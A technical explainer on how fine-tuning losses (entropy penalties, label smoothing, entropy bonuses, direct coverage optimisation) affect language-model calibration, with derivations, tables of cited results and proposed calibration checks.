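The ECE is 15 points, but even a low ECE doesn't make confidence informative. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 60%, which is its overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero, but confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence does this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.81 in the table and would be 0.5 if confidence were constant.

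### Confidence in a token and in an answer

A language model's "confidence" can refer to its next token or its final answer. An entropy penalty with $\lambda = 8$ can make a model assign 98.5% probability to "of" when the demonstrations use "of" and "by" equally often. As a prediction of the next token, this is overconfident by 48.5 percentage points. But both words lead to the same equation, so the model's confidence in its final answer may still be well calibrated.

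Confidence in a final answer is the total probability of all the outputs that reach it. There are too many to add up, so researchers sample several outputs and count how many reach the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that pretrained models are remarkably well calibrated in this sense, even though their training loss applies only to tokens. The paper explains this by linking calibration to how close a model is to the lowest achievable loss. If that is right, a training term that moves the model away from that minimum could worsen calibration.

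### Entropy terms and proper scoring rules

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true frequencies give the lowest expected loss. If $q$ is the true distribution and $p$ the model's, the expected cross-entropy is

$$H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the second is zero only when $p$ equals $q$.

An entropy term usually moves the minimum. Take a kind of yes-or-no question on which "yes" is right 70% of the time, as far as the model can tell. With an entropy penalty of strength $\lambda$, the loss is stationary where

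$$p - q = \lambda\, p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for "yes" and $q$ is 0.7. Setting $p = q$ solves the equation only if $q$ is 0, ½ or 1, so $p = 0.7$ is not a solution. For an entropy bonus, the equation is the same but with the sign of $\lambda$ reversed.

Label smoothing also raises entropy, but by changing the target. It takes a fraction $\beta$ of the probability from the demonstrated token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Meister and colleagues show that this is equivalent to penalising the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model, whereas an entropy bonus penalises the divergence in the other direction.

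The table shows where each loss has its minimum, and how often a sampled answer would then be right.

| Loss | Probability of "yes" | Sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70% | 58% |
| With entropy penalty, λ = 0.5 | 81% | 62% |
| With entropy penalty, λ = 1 | 90% | 66% |
| With entropy penalty, λ = 8 | 99% | 70% |
| With entropy bonus, weight 0.5 | 64% | 55% |
| With label smoothing, β = 0.1 | 68% | 57% |

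The penalty raises sampled accuracy by making the model overconfident, so sampled pass@1 can rise while calibration worsens. Greedy decoding gives "yes" in every row. At $\lambda = 8$ there is also a second, shallower minimum, where a model that initially gives "no" the higher probability ends up assigning it 98%, although "no" is right 30% of the time.

A short fine-tuning run may never reach these end points. A penalty can also improve calibration if the model starts out underconfident, just as a bonus can if it starts out overconfident.

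### Overconfidence from limited data

Expected cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, but a training set usually has only one answer per prompt. The training loss on that prompt is lowest when the demonstrated answer has a probability of 100%, even if it would be right only 70% of the time on similar prompts. A network can therefore keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its logits after its accuracy stops improving. The logits remain large on new prompts, where the answers may be wrong.

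Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, observed this in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They sorted multiple-choice science questions by whether the model already knew the answers, then built six equal-sized training sets with different proportions of known and unknown questions. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions grew, and even a one-fifth share harmed it. When all the questions were known, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. Average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers, and the AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions. Deleting a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another.

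An entropy penalty might aggravate this, because it keeps raising the top token's logit after cross-entropy has nearly stopped doing so.

Fine-tuning doesn't always lower entropy, and low entropy is a sign of overconfidence only if the model's accuracy is lower than its confidence. Wang, Gu and colleagues describe overconfidence as a common result of SFT, but in their CurioSFT experiments ordinary SFT raised the model's token-level entropy from 0.15 to 0.31, while its average mathematics accuracy rose from 21.2% to 48.5%.

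### The cost under repeated sampling

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, studied how overconfidence hurts results when a user can test many answers. They fine-tuned the base Llama-3-8B model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems to give final answers without working. They tested it on 500 other problems, drawing up to about 4,000 samples for each.

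| Passes through the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Longer training with cross-entropy improved the first attempt but made it less useful to take many attempts. The probability of the greedy answer also rose, and by the end of training only a small share of the highly confident answers were right. A 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

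At the largest sample counts, scores partly reflect how widely a model guesses. On AIME 2024, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, pass@4k fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. But 4,000 uniformly random guesses would include the right answer 98% of the time, so even the higher score is no evidence of mathematical ability.

A two-problem example shows why pass@1 and pass@k can diverge. A model that is certain of its answer to both problems, but right on only one, scores 50% however many samples it draws. A model that gives the right answer a 10% probability on each problem scores 10% with one sample, overtakes the first model at seven, and approaches 100% as it draws more.

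The paper proves that the best confidence in the top answer falls as the number of samples grows. In the yes-or-no question, if the model gives "yes" a probability $x$, the chance that all $N$ samples are wrong is $0.7(1-x)^N + 0.3x^N$. This chance is smallest at $x = 100\%$ for one sample, 70% for two and 51% for sixteen, so the calibrated probability is best only for two samples. Some of the proofs assume an "approximately well calibrated" model, but this only requires that answers the model ranks higher are right at least as often as those it ranks lower. An overconfident model can meet that requirement.

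The proposed remedy, direct coverage optimisation (DCO), trains for the number of samples that the user will draw. If $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated answer, the loss is

$$-\log\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$$

This is the negative log-probability that the demonstrated answer appears at least once in $N$ samples. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$F = \frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

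At $N = 1$ the factor is 1 and the two losses are identical. At $N = 256$ it is 0.57 when $p$ is 0.4%, 0.21 when $p$ is 1%, and almost zero when $p$ is 10%. Training therefore gives little weight to a problem once a few hundred samples would probably solve it. This prevents overconfidence but doesn't push the model towards calibration, because the loss barely rewards raising $p$ above a few per cent, even on a problem the model could answer reliably.

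When models answered directly, each version of DCO did best when the number of samples at test time was close to the $N$ used in training, and versions with a large $N$ did poorly with few samples. When models wrote out worked solutions, the probability of an answer was a sum over all derivations, so Chen, Raventós and colleagues estimated it from 64 samples per training problem. Generating those samples took about ten times as much computation as the training step.

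| Passes through the data | Loss | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | DCO, N = 64 | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | DCO, N = 64 | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | DCO, N = 64 | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

Overconfidence was milder and did less harm here than with direct answers. Cross-entropy's pass@64 fell by less than a point after the third pass. DCO's best pass@64 was 2.6 points higher than cross-entropy's best, but its best pass@1 was 1.6 points lower.

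In formal theorem proving, limiting a model's confidence at each proof step raised the success rate on one benchmark from 55.6% to at most 56.5%. Combining five models with different limits raised it to 62.2%, compared with 57.0% for a cross-entropy model given the same total number of attempts. Most of that gain came from the variety in how the models searched rather than from any one confidence limit.

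Dhanakshirur and colleagues call this line of work complementary to theirs because it concerns repeated sampling, while they address single samples. But the two methods push confidence in opposite directions, so a developer who doesn't know how many samples users will draw has to choose between them.

### Label smoothing and entropy bonuses

Several groups have measured ECE after fine-tuning, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Huang, Lu and Zeng found that publicly available instruction-tuned models were visibly more overconfident than their pretrained versions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same for every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

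Huang, Lu and Zeng then fine-tuned three models with and without label smoothing at $\beta = 0.1$. These are the MMLU results for one of their three instruction datasets:

| Model | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, label smoothing | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.6 | 2.8 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0 | 1.2 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 34.1 | 2.0 | 53.3% | 53.1% |

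Label smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 combinations of model, training data and benchmark, with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped much less on Llama-3 models with one and three billion parameters. The paper argues that small models with large vocabularies cannot concentrate their probability enough to become overconfident. Gemma-2-2B does not fit this explanation well, because it is small, has the largest vocabulary of the three, and was by far the most overconfident. The paper attributes this to a cap on the model's logits, but a cap shrinks logits, which should make high confidence harder to reach under the paper's own bound.

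Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how label smoothing could affect generated text. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that minimizes the loss spreads 10% of its probability evenly over the vocabulary at every position. The chance of sampling 200 tokens without drawing any from that 10% is below one in a billion.

Wang, Shi and colleagues apply their remedies only to examples with a low loss, which they take as a sign that the model already knows them. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over five multiple-choice tasks. The last column shows the average over four MMLU subjects after training only on the science questions.

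| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, unfamiliar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.8% | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature adjusted afterwards | 83.8% | 11.4 | 17.9 |
| Label smoothing on known examples | 84.4% | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| Entropy bonus on known examples | 84.5% | 6.1 | 5.8 |

Applying the same terms to every example lowered accuracy, probably because the model learned less from unfamiliar material. The bonus row is the most relevant to entropy penalties, because it shows that raising entropy on familiar examples corrects overconfidence, so lowering entropy there should worsen it.

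### Calibration under an entropy penalty

No published study appears to have measured calibration after SFT with an entropy penalty on demonstrations. Dhanakshirur and colleagues report accuracy only.

Label-free entropy minimisation offers indirect evidence about calibration. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) names overconfidence as a potential pitfall. It tracks accuracy and confidence during training and finds that they correlate most strongly when confidence is computed from the last few tokens of a response. This correlation doesn't establish calibration, because it could be high even if every confidence were 30 percentage points too high. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer, as He and colleagues did, can make a model almost certain of that answer, whether or not it is correct.

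The GSM8K results also hint at overconfidence. Under cross-entropy, sampled accuracy was 10.9 points below greedy accuracy, but at $\lambda = 8$ the gap was only 0.9 points (57.3% sampled, 58.2% greedy). A model that gave the same answer every time would have no gap. If the penalised model is close to that, its samples agree almost perfectly even on problems it gets wrong, and its ECE is around 40 points. The small gap doesn't prove this, since samples can disagree with each other and still be right as often as the greedy answer. Dhanakshirur and colleagues drew eight samples per problem, so they could check by counting how often the samples agreed, without further training.

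### What users lose and how to check

When wrong answers have as little entropy as right ones, users can no longer use confidence to decide which answers to trust. In the example with 100 questions, someone who reviews the 50 least confident answers finds 35 of the 40 errors. If fine-tuning raises every confidence to 99%, the reviewer has to pick 50 answers at random and finds 20 errors on average. Any system that relies on confidence to abstain, ask a person or call a stronger model has the same problem. Majority voting stops helping too, because the samples all repeat the same mistake.

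Lowering the reported confidence to 60% across the board would bring the ECE to zero, and the reviewer would still find only 20 errors. A test of a penalised model therefore needs more than one measure:

- **Entropy against held-out loss.** Cao and colleagues define entropy calibration error as the gap between the entropy of a model's outputs and its loss on real text. The two are equal for a model that matches the true distribution. For two equally common tokens at $\lambda = 8$, the entropy is 0.08 and the loss is 2.12, so this check would detect even a harmless preference for one wording.
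- **ECE for final answers.** Agreement among samples can serve as the confidence. With 500 problems in ten equal bins, chance alone can produce an ECE of several points, so small differences between models mean little.
- **AUROC for right and wrong answers.** This shows whether confidence still separates them, which ECE cannot.

The last two checks are worth repeating at several sampling temperatures. If a higher temperature makes the penalised model's samples disagree mainly on the problems it gets wrong, the penalty changed only the scale of its confidence, and a user can reverse that by raising the temperature. If the samples disagree just as much on problems it gets right, the penalty has removed the information about which answers are likely to be wrong.
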